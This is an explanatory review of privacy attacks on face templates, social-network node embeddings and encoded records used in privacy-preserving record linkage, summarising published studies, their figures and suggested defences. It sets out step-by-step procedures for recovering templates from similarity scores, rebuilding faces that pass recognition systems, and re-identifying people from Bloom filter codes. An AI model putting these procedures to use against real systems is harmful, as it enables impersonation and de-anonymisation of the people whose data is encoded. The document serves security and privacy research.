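*Do Not Return Similarity* (Tan and Zhou, 2019) describes a self-service machine at a Chinese exit and entry office that asked users for an ID number, compared their faces with the stored record and showed the similarity score on its screen. Anyone who knew another person's number could have collected scores by presenting different faces. Tan and Zhou asked five AI developers about the practice, and none thought the scores were sensitive. One considered them necessary because they help staff find out why a machine keeps rejecting genuine users.

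An attacker usually needs fewer scores than the template has numbers, because faces don't vary equally in all directions. With a FaceNet encoder that produces 512 numbers, Tan and Zhou needed only 39 distances to bring the average error below a tenth of the matching threshold.

Choosing the queries well also reduces the number of scores an attacker needs. In *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?*, Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026) used the directions in which face embeddings vary most as queries, and about 50 scores were enough to bring the error below 1%. With random vectors, the same calculation needed more than 500. They assume the attacker can send any vector to the part of the system that compares templates, for example by controlling the camera's software. Encrypting the stored template doesn't prevent this attack if the comparison still gives accurate scores.

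The figure of 50 may not hold for other encoders. When Kim and colleagues kept only the best 100 directions of another ArcFace model, the resulting templates had an average similarity of just 0.64 to the true ones. But an attacker doesn't need an exact copy to get past the system, since more than 97% of these incomplete templates were still close enough to pass at a false match rate of 10⁻⁶.

### When the system answers only yes or no

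Hiding the score slows the attacker down without removing the leak. In two dimensions, the vectors that the system accepts form an arc with the template at its centre. An attacker who finds both ends of the arc can work out the middle. Rahimi and colleagues extend this idea to 512 dimensions:

1. The attacker submits vectors of other people's faces until the system accepts one by mistake. At a false match rate of 10⁻³, this takes about 1,000 attempts on average.
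2. From the accepted vector, the attacker moves in a random direction to a point that the system rejects.
3. The attacker tests the point halfway between the accepted and rejected vectors, and keeps halving the gap. After 20 tests, the gap is about a millionth of its original size.
4. The resulting vector q lies on the boundary, where its similarity to the template equals the threshold T. This gives the equation q · t = T.
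5. The attacker repeats steps 2 to 4 until there are 512 equations, and solves them for t.

The total is about 1,000 + 20 × 512 = 11,240 attempts. In tests with two encoders and two photo collections, the error was below 1% of the threshold for 97.6% to 100% of the templates. Using an image generator to rule out vectors that don't correspond to plausible faces reduced the number of attempts to about 2,000. Locking an account after a few failures would stop either version, provided the attacker can't get around the lock.

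### From a template to a face

An attacker who has stolen or calculated a template may want to turn it into a picture, to see what the person looks like or to impersonate them. In *LBFTI*, Shen, Gan and colleagues (2026) train separate networks to generate the eyebrows, eyes, nose, mouth and skin from the template, and another network to combine them into a complete face. The attacker gets the training data by running the victim's encoder on public photographs.

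Shen and colleagues tested the rebuilt faces in two ways. The first test compared each rebuilt face with the photograph behind the template, to see whether it would fool the system the template leaked from. The second, harder test compared it with other photographs of the same person, to see whether it captured the person and not just one picture. On LFW, at a false match rate of 10⁻³, an ArcFace system accepted 99.9% of the rebuilt faces in the first test and 95.1% in the second. For the best earlier method they tried, the acceptance rate in the second test was 69.8%.

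On AgeDB, which contains photographs of people at very different ages, the acceptance rate for reconstructed faces compared with other photographs of the same person fell to 33.0%. Poor reconstruction doesn't explain the whole drop, because genuine photographs taken decades apart are also harder to match. In a survey, 85% of participants judged the new method's faces more similar to the originals than faces produced by rival methods. That comparison doesn't show whether someone who knew the person would recognise them from the reconstruction.

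Attackers can also use a ready-made generator that produces faces from the vectors of one particular encoder. They only have to train a small network to convert the victim's templates into vectors that the generator can use. *Face Reconstruction from Face Embeddings using Adapter to a Face Foundation Model* (2024) showed that this takes little computing power.

Han, Li and Denzler (2026), in *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, tested this approach on 1,000 photographs of people who were not in the training data. They submitted the rebuilt faces to four recognition systems other than the one that had produced the templates. For one common encoder, these systems accepted between 66% and 99% of the faces, averaging 84%. Without the conversion network, the average was 7.5%. The threshold was lenient, with a false match rate of 1%, so the results are not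 directly comparable with those of Shen and colleagues.

Templates from four systems designed for privacy gave average acceptance rates of 68% to 84%. These systems disguise the photograph before encoding it but leave the template unprotected. Han and colleagues also attacked templates protected by a further transformation, and results varied widely. With one method, MLP-Hash, the four systems still accepted 55% to 82% of the faces. MLP-Hash is meant to use a different secret for each person, but Han and colleagues used the same one for everybody, which probably made the attack easier.

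### A face rebuilt from 100 scores

Kim and colleagues combined recovering a template with drawing a face, and tested the attack on Amazon Rekognition, a commercial service. Rekognition compares two photographs and returns a confidence score from 0 to 100. The attacker can't submit vectors or see templates, and doesn't know which encoder Amazon uses.

The attacker prepares 100 face images whose vectors, in an encoder of the attacker's own, point along the 100 directions in which faces vary most. Rekognition compares each image with the target's photograph, and the attacker converts the scores into estimated cosine similarities. The target's template in the attacker's own encoder is then roughly

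ŷ = AᵀS⁻¹s

where the rows of A are the vectors of the 100 images, s holds their similarities to the target, and S holds their similarities to one another according to Rekognition. S corrects for differences between the two encoders. If Rekognition considers two of the images more alike than the attacker's encoder does, S⁻¹ prevents the attacker from counting what they have in common twice. Finally, an image generator turns ŷ into a face, which the attacker submits.

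Rekognition accepted 92.8% of the rebuilt faces on LFW at a threshold of 99, which Amazon recommends for law enforcement, and 99.9% at the default threshold of 80. When Kim and colleagues repeated an earlier attack with the same number of queries, its acceptance rate at the higher threshold was 0.3%. The budget of 100 covers only queries about the target. To fill in S, the attacker must also compare their own images with one another, which makes 4,950 pairs, but they can reuse those results for every target.

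Three public encoders accepted 33% to 89% of the rebuilt faces at a false match rate of 10⁻⁶. The encoder that differed most from the attacker's in design and training accepted the fewest.

The accepted faces often looked unlike the target to a human eye, so a high acceptance rate doesn't mean the attacker has learned what the target looks like. Kim and colleagues also sent image files straight to the service, but a camera that checks for a live person might reject a printed copy.

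Withholding the confidence score would stop outsiders from carrying out this attack, but employees with access to the raw results could still do it. Kim and colleagues also tried an encoder trained to arrange face embeddings differently from the usual public encoders. It accepted only 0.13% of the rebuilt faces, but they did not test it against an attacker who had adapted to it.

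## Social network embeddings

A node embedding is a vector that represents one member of a network. It is computed from that member's connections, so unlike a face template, it also contains information about other people. Companies use node embeddings to suggest new friends, sort members into groups, and look for bots and fraud. Anyone else who obtains the vectors may be able to work out who knows whom, and a person's friends can reveal their politics or religion.

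### How friendships become vectors

Perozzi, Al-Rfou and Skiena (2014), in *DeepWalk*, adapted a method for learning word vectors from sentences. DeepWalk makes its own sentences by wandering through the network:

1. Starting from a member, it moves to a randomly chosen friend, then to a random friend of that friend, and so on for a fixed number of steps. It takes several such walks from every member.
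2. It treats each walk as a sentence, with members as words, and records who appears within a few steps of whom.
3. It adjusts each member's vector so that the vector better predicts who appears nearby.

Members who keep appearing near the same people end up with similar vectors.

An example network has five people. Ada, Ben and Cem are all friends with one another, Cem is also friends with Dora, and Dora is friends with Emil. One walk might visit Ada, Ben, Cem, Dora and Emil in that order. If DeepWalk pairs each person with those up to two steps before or after them in the walk, it pairs Ada with Ben and Cem, but not with Dora or Emil.

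Chanpuriya, Musco and colleagues (2021), in *DeepWalking Backwards*, explain that DeepWalk in effect looks for vectors whose products approximate the logarithm of a ratio. The ratio compares how often two members appear together with how often they would do so by chance. For members i and j it is

(v/T) × Σᵣ pᵣ(i, j) / dⱼ

Here r runs from 1 to T, the number of steps in the window, and pᵣ(i, j) is the probability that a walk from i is at j after r steps. dⱼ is the number of friends j has, and v is the sum of everyone's friend counts, which is 10 in this network. A walk from Ada is at Ben after one step with probability 1/2, and after two steps, by way of Cem, with probability 1/6. Ben has two friends, so the ratio for a two-step window is 10/2 × (1/2 + 1/6)/2 = 1.67.

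| Pair | Friends? | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Dora and Emil | Yes | 2.50 |
| Ada and Ben | Yes | 1.67 |
| Ada and Cem, Ben and Cem | Yes | 1.25 |
| Cem and Dora | Yes | 0.83 |
| Cem and Emil | No | 0.83 |
| Ada and Dora, Ben and Dora | No | 0.42 |
| Ada and Emil, Ben and Emil | No | 0 |

An attacker who knew there were five friendships and picked the pairs with the highest ratios would get four right and have a 50% chance of getting the fifth. Cem and Emil are not friends, but their ratio is high because every walk that leaves Emil goes through Dora, and half of those walks continue to Cem.

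The vectors used in practice are too short to store this table exactly. A network of 10,000 members has about 50 million pairs, but a vector of 128 numbers for each member gives only 1.28 million numbers in total. The embedding therefore loses some of the table's detail, and what an attacker can learn depends on which details remain.

Network embeddings can preserve group structure even when they have only one or two dimensions. Perozzi and colleagues represented each member of a karate club with two numbers, and the clusters in the club's network occupied separate regions of the plot. *Convergence Guarantees for the DeepWalk Embedding on Block Models* (2024) used a simulated network of 600 members in three groups, with links four times as likely within a group as between groups. One number per member was enough to separate the groups completely.

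### The friends of a deleted member

Suppose Ben deletes his account. The platform removes his friendships and his vector but keeps everyone else's vectors, because computing a new embedding after every deletion would take a lot of computation. Some of the walks used to train those vectors passed through Ben, so the vectors may still show who his friends were.

Ellers, Cochez and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy Attacks on Network Embeddings*, tested whether an attacker could find them. Their attacker has the old vectors and the remaining friendships, and knows the platform's embedding method and its settings. The attack has five steps:

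1. The attacker computes a new embedding of the network without Ben.
2. For every pair of remaining members, the attacker works out how much the cosine distance between their vectors differs between the old and new embeddings. Comparing coordinates would be less useful, because two embeddings of the same network can differ by a rotation, which changes the coordinates but not the distances.
3. The attacker summarises each member's changes in a histogram with ten bins and adds the member's number of remaining friends.
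4. To learn what a former friend's histogram looks like, the attacker removes another member, whose friends are still on record, and measures the changes again. Ellers and colleagues did this with ten members for each attack.
5. A classifier trained on these examples ranks the remaining members by how likely they are to have been Ben's friends.

Former friends tend to show larger changes than other members, but adding up the changes didn't identify them well enough, so the attack needs a classifier.

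Ellers and colleagues tested the attack on 2,000 Facebook users, 1,788 members of Hamsterster (a defunct network for people who like hamsters), 2,000 computer scientists linked by joint papers in the DBLP bibliography, and a simulated network of 1,000 members. From each network they deleted 15 members, one at a time: five with few connections, five with a medium number and five with many. They tried four embedding methods. The table shows two, HOPE, which factorizes a matrix of how well connected each pair of members is, and node2vec, a close relative of DeepWalk.

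| Network | AUC, HOPE | Friends in top ten, HOPE | AUC, node2vec | Friends in top ten, node2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 0.91 | 60% | 0.72 | 41% |
| Hamsterster | 0.83 | 39% | 0.66 | 27% |
| DBLP | 0.96 | 16% | 0.60 | 8% |
| Simulated | 0.63 | 34% | 0.72 | 36% |

AUC is the chance that the attack ranks a former friend above another member, so random guessing scores 0.5. The top-ten columns give the share of the ten highest-ranked members who were friends.

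The top-ten figures understate the leak for people with few friends. For these Facebook users, only 12% of the top ten candidates from HOPE vectors were real friends, but a user with one friend can't score above 10%. The AUC for these users rounded to 1.00, so their friends were usually at or near the top of the list. With node2vec, none of their friends were in the top ten. For Facebook users with a medium or large number of friends, 84% of the top ten candidates were real friends with HOPE and about 60% with node2vec.

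Some of the changes the attacker measures in node2vec embeddings are noise, because node2vec's vectors vary from run to run, whereas HOPE produces almost the same vectors every time. Averaging the distances over several embeddings of each network improved the attack, but a real attacker would normally have only one embedding that includes the deleted member.

The attack seldom recovered anyone's exact set of friends. When the classifier had to decide whether each candidate was a friend, instead of ranking them, its average F1 was at most 0.34 on the three real networks. An F1 of 1 means finding every friend and naming nobody else. Ellers and colleagues argue that a few likely friends may still be enough to identify the deleted person, and conclude that a platform has to retrain or at least modify the remaining vectors.

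Part of the attack's success may come from members' friend counts rather than the old vectors. The classifier uses both, and people with many friends are more likely to have been friends with any given person. Testing the attack with friend counts alone would show how much the vectors add. Larger networks would also be harder to attack, since the top-ten figures fell as the simulated networks grew. Real platforms would add another difficulty, because many people leave between one embedding and the next.

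### Reconstructing a network from its vectors

An attacker who doesn't know the remaining friendships can try to recover them all from the vectors. Researchers call this graph reconstruction ("graph" is the mathematical term for a network). Link inference is the narrower task of deciding whether two particular members are connected.

*Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Graph Embedding* (Duddu, Boutet and Shejwalkar, 2020) describes an attack that reconstructs the links in one part of a network from its vectors. The attacker knows the links in another part and uses them to train an encoder that turns links into vectors and a decoder that turns vectors back into links. The attacker then applies the decoder to the stolen vectors. In tests on networks of scientific papers linked by citations, the attack's AUC was 0.65 on Cora and Citeseer and 0.94 on PubMed.

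The results for link inference don't fit these figures. Duddu and colleagues report an accuracy of 91% on Cora, 93% on Citeseer and only 57% on PubMed, where guessing would score 50%. A poorly chosen cut-off could explain the low figure for PubMed, because AUC depends only on the ranking, but it can't explain the Cora result. If half the tested pairs were linked and the attack classified 91% of all pairs correctly, it must have ranked linked pairs above unlinked ones at least 81% of the time, which means an AUC of at least 0.81. The two Cora scores must therefore come from different sets of pairs, or from a test in which most pairs were unlinked and predicting no link was usually right.

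The attack also might not work on someone else's vectors. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Inference Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks*, point out that the decoder only multiplies two vectors together, so it cannot learn from the known part of the network. *Finding MNEMON* (2022) applied the same rule to Cora vectors from four standard encoders, proposing links between the most similar pairs in the whole network, and got an F1 of at most 0.016. For three of the encoders, the proposed network had several times as many triangles (groups of three nodes that are all linked) as the real one, so the most similar pairs probably came from a few dense clusters.

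Linking each node to its own nearest neighbours works far better, with an F1 of 0.42 to 0.52 on the same vectors. The attacker needs to know roughly how many links a node has, and can estimate this from similar public networks. For a Facebook network of 4,039 members, samples from other social networks gave an estimate of 46 friends per member, and the true average was 44. The attacker doesn't need the encoder or any part of the network. If a company gave an outside analyst the vectors instead of the list of friendships, the analyst could try this attack.

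The same distance between two vectors can indicate friendship in a sparse part of a network but mean little in a crowded one. *Finding MNEMON* therefore introduces an attack, MNEMON, that learns a measure of similarity in which some coordinates have more weight than others. MNEMON uses this measure to build a candidate network, and a second model tries to reconstruct that network from the vectors. MNEMON is more likely to keep the links that the second model reproduces with high confidence, and it uses the revised network to help improve the weights for the next round.

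MNEMON's F1 ranged from 0.31 to 0.61 across four networks and four encoders, and from 0.35 to 0.48 on Facebook. With DeepWalk vectors of the Facebook network, MNEMON found 47% of all friendships, and 44% of the friendships it proposed were real, compared with about 1% for randomly chosen pairs. The nearest-neighbour attack did almost as well on these vectors using only their closeness, with an F1 of 0.44 against MNEMON's 0.46, and its triangle counts were more accurate than MNEMON's. Shortening the vectors from 256 numbers to 64 gave little protection against MNEMON.

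Node embeddings can also reveal users' traits, because people tend to befriend others like themselves. Duddu and colleagues trained probes to predict which of 18 location classes LastFM users belonged to, and reached F1 scores of up to 0.83 with node2vec and 0.65 with DeepWalk. Probes for Facebook users' gender scored about 0.6, which may be little better than always guessing the most common gender.

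### Solving for the network

Nearest-neighbour attacks consider one pair or one person at a time. An attacker who knows how the encoder works can instead search for a network that accounts for all the vectors together. In the five-person example, this breaks the tie between the pairs Cem–Dora and Cem–Emil. If Cem were friends with Emil instead of Dora, Dora and Emil would swap places in the table, giving Ada–Emil a ratio of 0.42 and Ada–Dora a ratio of 0. The table shows the reverse, so Cem's friend must be Dora.

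Chanpuriya and colleagues prove that this approach can recover a network exactly under ideal conditions. Let A be the table of friendships, with 1 for friends and 0 for everyone else, and let D be a matrix with each member's number of friends on its diagonal. The normalised Laplacian is

L = I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2)

where I is the identity matrix. As the window T grows, T times the table of logarithms approaches

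M = v D^(−1/2) (L⁺ − I) D^(−1/2) + J

L⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of L, a substitute for the inverse that L lacks, and J is a matrix of ones. An attacker who has M and v can work backwards:

1. Solve (M − J)x = −1, where −1 stands for a column of minus ones. Multiplying x by v gives each member's number of friends, and therefore D.
2. Subtract J from M, divide by v, multiply by D^(1/2) on both sides and add I. The result is L⁺.
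3. Take the pseudo-inverse of L⁺ to get L, and solve the definition of L for A.

The proof requires a connected network whose table A has an inverse. It also requires that the members can't be split into two sets with friendships only between the sets.

Ordinary embeddings don't meet these conditions, because their windows usually cover about ten steps and their vectors have far fewer numbers than the network has members. For these embeddings, Chanpuriya and colleagues start with an estimated link probability for every pair of members. They calculate the table of ratios that these probabilities would produce, compare it with the one implied by the vectors, and adjust the probabilities to reduce the difference. The attacker must know the number of links. They used NetMF, a variant of DeepWalk that computes and compresses the table directly.

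The method found networks whose vectors closely matched those of the original networks, but when the vectors were short, many of the individual links were wrong. Given 32-number vectors for a simulated network of 1,000 members in four groups, it produced a network with the same groups but different links within them. On six real networks, including email contacts, bloggers and YouTube users, the reconstructions also preserved the average number of steps between members. With at least 128 numbers per vector, they preserved the share of links leading out of each of the largest communities as well. Triangle counts were often badly wrong when the vectors were short.

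Two networks with different friendships can have almost the same vectors, so an attacker who has only the vectors can't tell which network is real. Longer vectors leave fewer possible networks. When each of the 1,000 members of a simulated network had a vector of 1,000 numbers, the reconstruction method recovered every link. Even with short vectors, a reconstruction can show which group a person belongs to. Membership in a political party or a circle of patients may be more sensitive than any single friendship.

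The method depends on knowing how the owner made the vectors. In tests on Cora, *Finding MNEMON* used random values in place of scaling factors that an outsider wouldn't have, and F1 was at most 0.027.

### One vector for a whole network

Some applications need a single vector for an entire network, for example to predict whether a molecule, treated as a network of atoms, is toxic. A graph neural network starts with a vector describing each node, repeatedly mixes in the vectors of the node's neighbours, and then pools all the node vectors into one, most simply by averaging them.

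Zhang and colleagues tested what a network's vector reveals, using networks that represent proteins and other molecules. Their attacker collects similar networks, obtains their vectors from the same encoder and trains a classifier on those vectors. For proteins averaging 284 nodes, the classifier chose the correct one of two size ranges 90% of the time, compared with 54% for a prediction based on the average size of the attacker's own examples. The attack could also estimate density, the share of possible links that exist. Accuracy fell when the ranges were narrower, and was sometimes close to guessing when the encoder used simple averaging.

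An attacker may also want to know whether a network contains a particular piece, such as a patented chemical structure. The attacker encodes the piece, subtracts its vector from the network's stolen vector, and feeds the difference to a classifier. The classifier's AUC reached 0.98 when the piece contained 80% of a protein's nodes. When the piece contained 20% of a network's nodes, the AUC for one encoder ranged from 0.64 to 0.82, depending on the dataset.

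These scores may overstate what the attack can do, because the test's examples of absent pieces came from other networks. The classifier could succeed by detecting a general resemblance, such as similar atoms, without establishing that the piece is present. A harder test would create the absent examples by adding or removing a few links in a piece that is present. In a social network, even a piece with 20% of the members would require the attacker to know a large part of the network already, so the results provide little evidence about whether the attack could find a small circle of friends.

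Zhang and colleagues also reconstructed whole networks, each from a single vector. The method is so slow that it works only for networks with tens of nodes, and it aims to match general statistics instead of individual links. On two collections of molecules, the reconstructions matched the originals almost perfectly in how often a node's neighbours are linked to each other. That is a weak test, because atoms in a molecule rarely form triangles. On a collection of enzymes, the similarity was only 0.49 to 0.66, where 1 is a perfect match.

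### Spectral embeddings

Spectral embeddings come directly from the Laplacian L. An eigenvector of L is a list of numbers, one per member, that multiplication by L only scales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. The encoder finds the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, and each member's vector consists of that member's entries in them.

*Spectral Embeddings Leak Graph Topology* (Nguyen-Cong, Hy and Dinh, 2026) studies organisations or users who train a model together and share spectral embeddings instead of links. Each embedding covers a small patch of the network, such as one member and that member's friends. The attacker sees the embeddings and their eigenvalues, and knows which members belong to each patch.

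To recover the links within a patch, the attacker calculates how heat would spread through it:

H(t) = Σᵣ e^(−tλᵣ) uᵣuᵣᵀ

Here uᵣ is an eigenvector and λᵣ is its eigenvalue. The entry for two members shows how much of the heat placed at one has reached the other after time t. After a short time, more heat has reached direct neighbours than other members.

The attacker has only k eigenvectors, so each entry the attacker reconstructs can be wrong by up to η = e^(−tλₖ₊₁). Let γ be the gap between the smallest true entry for a linked pair and the largest for an unlinked pair. The errors can shrink this gap by at most 2η, so if γ > 2η, a single cut-off recovers every link in the patch exactly. Nguyen-Cong and colleagues give the full proof.

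They also prove that a gap exists at very short times, when t times the largest number of links any member has is at most 1/4. But the two proofs don't combine into a guarantee for shortened embeddings. At such times tλₖ₊₁ can't exceed 1/2, so η is at least e^(−1/2), or about 0.61, and γ would have to exceed 1.21. No gap can be that large, because all the entries lie between 0 and 1. The condition may hold at longer times for some patches, and an attack can succeed even when the condition fails, because the actual errors may be smaller than η.

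Nguyen-Cong and colleagues' broadest claim, the Spectral Leakage Proposition, is that an attacker can recover a whole network from a single embedding of it if the embedding includes enough eigenvectors. The recovery can reach any chosen accuracy in a reasonable time. The proposition assumes a clear difference between the last eigenvalue kept and the first one left out. They support it with a heuristic argument, not a proof, and list the missing steps as open problems.

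Their practical attack, AFR, differs from the procedure in the proposition. It reconstructs each patch from the spread of heat and scores how reliable the result is. It then joins overlapping patches, starting with the most reliable, by rotating one embedding until their shared members line up. AFR had the best F1 on seven of nine datasets, with 0.74 on Cora and 0.65 on BlogCatalog, a network of bloggers.

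Nguyen-Cong and colleagues also tested AFR on embeddings with added noise. Smaller values of the parameter ε mean more noise. The table compares the attack's F1 with the accuracy of an ordinary classifier that uses the same embeddings to sort members into categories.

| ε | Attack F1, Cora | Classifier accuracy, Cora | Attack F1, BlogCatalog | Classifier accuracy, BlogCatalog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
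| No noise | 0.74 | 81% | 0.65 | 70% |
| 5 | 0.68 | 79% | 0.60 | 66% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 73% | 0.52 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.37 | 65% | 0.35 | 53% |

Adding enough noise to halve the attack's score on Cora reduced the classifier's accuracy by 16 percentage points. The ε privacy guarantee applies to each embedding separately, so it is weaker against an attacker who combines many of them.

AFR's scores don't measure how much the vectors themselves leak, because the attacker already knows who is in each patch. In the main test on Cora, a patch consisted of one node and its direct neighbours. If the attacker knows which node is at the centre, the membership list alone reveals all of that node's links. With patches for 60% of the nodes, these lists would miss only the links between two nodes without patches, about 16% of the total. An attacker who ignored the vectors and linked every node in a patch to its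 centre would get an F1 of about 0.91, well above AFR's 0.74.

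## Encoded personal records matched by their similarities

An attacker can sometimes identify whom encoded records describe using only the similarities between the records. A common task in medical research and official statistics reveals these similarities to outsiders.

A hospital and a death registry may want to match records of the same person, for example to study how long patients live after an operation. They often have no ID number in common, so they compare names, addresses and dates of birth. An exact comparison misses many matches because people move and clerks misspell names. Privacy rules also often forbid the two sides from exchanging names. In privacy-preserving record linkage, each side encodes these details so that similar details get similar codes.

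In the setup that Heng, Armknecht and colleagues (2022) describe in *On the effectiveness of graph matching attacks against privacy-preserving record linkage*, each database holder gives every record a random number. It sends the numbers and the encoded identifying details to a linkage unit, and the numbers and medical data to an analyst. The linkage unit compares the encoded details and tells the analyst which numbers belong together. This keeps the medical data from the linkage unit and the names from the analyst. *Information Leakage in Data Linkage* (2025) points out that the encoding protects only the identifying details. If the linkage unit can work out the names, it learns who is in the database, which is sensitive in itself for a prison register or a clinic.

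### Bloom filter codes

Most real linkage projects use Bloom filters. A Bloom filter is a row of bits, often 1,000 of them, that all start at 0. To encode a surname, the database holder splits it into overlapping pairs of letters, called bigrams. "Peters" gives pe, et, te, er and rs. A set of hash functions, typically 10 to 20, converts each bigram into positions in the row, and the holder sets the bits at those positions to 1. The hash functions depend on a secret key that the database holders share, so the linkage unit can't encode names itself.

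Names with many bigrams in common get codes with many 1s in common. The usual measure is the Dice similarity:

D = 2c / (a + b)

The similarity of two names is 2c / (a + b), where a and b are their numbers of bigrams and c is the number they share. "Petersen" has seven bigrams, including all five from "Peters", so the similarity is 2 × 5 / (5 + 7) = 0.83. The linkage unit applies the same formula to the 1s in the codes. The results are too high because different bigrams sometimes set the same bit. With 15 hash functions and 1,000 bits, two records of 30 bigrams each would have a similarity of about 0.36 even if they shared no bigrams.

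Like an embedding, a Bloom filter code has a fixed length and lies close to the codes of similar inputs. But it comes from a fixed rule instead of a trained model, and it reflects only spelling. Peggy is a short form of Margaret, but the two names share no bigrams, so any similarity between their codes is due to chance. Bloom filter codes also use a secret key, which prevents attackers from encoding guesses, a step that most attacks on text embeddings rely on.

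*Breaking BAD?* (Armknecht and Schäfer, 2026) lists several large projects that used Bloom filters. One in Brazil linked official records of about 114 million people, and one in Australia linked the health records of more than a million patients.

### Three names identified without the key

Early attacks on Bloom filters relied on common names. If one code occurs far more often than any other, it probably stands for the most common name. Similarities can also expose rare names.

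Suppose the linkage unit has three codes. Codes 1 and 2 have a similarity of 0.8, codes 1 and 3 have 0.3, and codes 2 and 3 have 0.2. Each code then has a different pair of similarities: 0.8 and 0.3 for code 1, 0.8 and 0.2 for code 2, and 0.3 and 0.2 for code 3.

A public list contains the surnames Petersen, Peters and Bergen. Rounded to one decimal, the Dice similarity is 0.8 for Petersen and Peters, 0.3 for Petersen and Bergen, and 0.2 for Peters and Bergen. If the codes belong to these three people, code 1 must be Petersen, code 2 Peters and code 3 Bergen. The attacker has identified all three without learning the key or reversing any hash. The attacker also submits no queries, whereas recovering a face template from similarity scores required query vectors that the attacker knew.

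In a list of thousands of names, many groups of three have these rounded similarities, so the attacker needs more exact figures or more neighbours for each name.

### Similarity tables at the UK statistics office

In reports published in 2013, the UK Office for National Statistics (ONS) described replacing names with keyed hashes, which are codes computed with a secret key. Similar names get unrelated hashes, so the ONS added a table of similarity scores between the original names to allow for misspellings.

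*Vulnerabilities in the use of similarity tables in combination with pseudonymisation* (Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague, 2017) showed that these scores can reveal the names, because anyone can compute the same scores from a public list of names. Among about 351,000 Australian surnames, 56% had a set of scores that no other surname had. Recognising one name also helps to find others. "Smith" is easy to recognise by its frequency, and 196 of the 206 names similar enough to appear with it in the table had unique sets of scores.

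The ONS table also contained misspelled names, which an outsider's list would lack. Culnane and colleagues therefore tested an attacker who knew only a random part of a table of 390,523 names. The attacker first identifies names whose scores are unique both in their own list and in the full table, then uses the links from those names to identify others. For instance, if an identified name has only one neighbour with a score of 17, the attacker can identify that neighbour.

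| Share of names the attacker knows | Names identified at the start | Share of known names recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 22,381 | 93% |
| 40% | 533 | 69% |
| 20% | 23 | 31% |
| 10% | 0 | 0% |

Every match was correct. With 10% of the names, the attack failed only because it had no starting point. A common name like Smith might have provided one.

Culnane and colleagues worked from the published reports, without access to the ONS data. The ONS kept the data in a secure research environment and strictly limited what researchers could bring in, so the weakness did not expose the data to the public. But the ONS had also written that the method should resist all currently feasible attacks, because others might reuse it in less controlled settings. Culnane and colleagues advise against using similarity tables in those settings.

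### The graph matching attack

The ONS attack works with exact scores, but Bloom filters distort them. In *A Graph Matching Attack on Privacy-Preserving Record Linkage* (2020), Vidanage, Christen and colleagues developed an attack that tolerates some distortion and works on any encoding that preserves similarities. It extends an idea from *A graph theoretic linkage attack on microdata in a metric space* (2014), which matched records in two files by comparing networks of their distances.

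The attacker can be the linkage unit itself. It has the codes and a list of names from the same population, such as a phone book, and knows or guesses which details the codes contain. It doesn't have the key. The attack has five steps:

1. The attacker guesses the encoding's settings, encodes some names from the list with a made-up key, and fits a curve that converts similarities between names into similarities between codes. A different key changes the codes but hardly changes their similarities.
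2. The attacker builds two networks, one of codes and one of names, and links each pair whose similarity is above a threshold between 0.2 and 0.4.
3. For each code and each name, the attacker computes a list of features. These include how many records share it, its length, how many neighbours it has, the average and spread of its similarities to them, and how densely the neighbours are linked to one another.
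4. The attacker compares the feature lists of codes and names by cosine similarity. To save time, a hashing method first sorts them into groups that are likely to match.
5. The attacker pairs each code with at most one name. A pair gets more weight if its cosine similarity is well above that of the competing pairs.

Vidanage and colleagues tested the attack on the names of 1,317 Titanic passengers, 25,343 simulated people from a training data set by the EU statistics office Eurostat, and 100,000 voters in North Carolina. They encoded the names with Bloom filters and with two methods meant to be safer. Tabulation min-hashing uses random tables to turn a record's bigrams into 1,000 bits, and records that share more bigrams have more matching bits. Two-step hashing turns a record into a set of whole numbers, and similar records share many of these numbers.

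On the Titanic data, more than 80% of the attack's most confident matches were correct for all three encodings. The table shows the share of all Eurostat records that the attack identified correctly, averaged over many settings, with and without the curve from step 1.

| Encoding | Details encoded | Without the curve | With the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom filter | First and last name | 21.5% | 39.8% |
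| Bloom filter | Names and street | 10.0% | 67.3% |
| Tabulation min-hashing | First and last name | 54.0% | 55.1% |
| Tabulation min-hashing | Names and street | 32.9% | 33.4% |
| Two-step hashing | First and last name | 27.2% | 58.8% |
| Two-step hashing | Names and street | 0.4% | 22.5% |

The curve helped little with tabulation min-hashing, whose similarities are already close to those of the names. Adding the street usually made the attack harder, because more records of different people became similar to one another. Bloom filters with the curve were an exception. The attack took up to about 15 hours on a large server, most of it spent computing the features.

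### How much the two lists must overlap

In these tests, the attacker's list contained exactly the people in the encoded database. For the Titanic and Eurostat data, the list was the same database in plain text. The two voter lists were two months apart but covered the same voters. Heng and colleagues argue that a real attacker would rarely have such a list. They measured the overlap between two databases as twice the number of people in both, divided by the sum of the databases' sizes.

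Heng and colleagues repeated the attack on Bloom filter codes of 4,000 randomly chosen Eurostat records. The attack's 1,000 most confident matches were all correct at full overlap, but none were correct below 90% overlap, even in the best of 400 results at each level. The attack also failed to identify anyone when 5,000 encoded people were all on a list of 10,000, which is an overlap of 67%. It worked at a slightly lower overlap on records from a single neighbourhood, where it still identified some people at 88%. Heng and colleagues suspect that relatives with the same surname and address made the network's structure more distinctive.

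When one list includes extra people, a name on it gains neighbours and its average similarity to them shifts, while the matching code's features stay the same. The ONS attack compares individual scores, which don't change when other people join the list. It recovered 69% of the known names when the attacker knew 40% of the table, an overlap of only 57% by the same formula. The need for a near-complete list is therefore a limit of the feature-based attack, and an attack that relied less on averages might work with fewer shared people. Some methods for aligning two learned embedding spaces need no shared records.

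Heng and colleagues suggest defending the encoded database by adding fake records. Adding 25% more records, all fake, reduced the attack's success from 100% to 0%. They give the new overlap as 80%, but their formula gives 89%. The attack still partly worked on a neighbourhood at close to that overlap, so a local clinic might need more fake records.

### Salting

Another defence is to attach extra text, called a salt, to each bigram before hashing it. If the salt is the year of birth, the "pe" of a Peters born in 1971 becomes "pe1971" and sets different bits from the "pe" of a Peters born in 1985. *Salting as a Countermeasure against Attacks on Privacy Preserving Record Linkage Techniques* (Chen, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) tested this on the Eurostat data.

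Salting stopped an older attack that looks for the bit patterns of frequent bigrams. The attack correctly matched 1,822 of 2,169 different first names without a salt, but none when letters from the first name were used as the salt.

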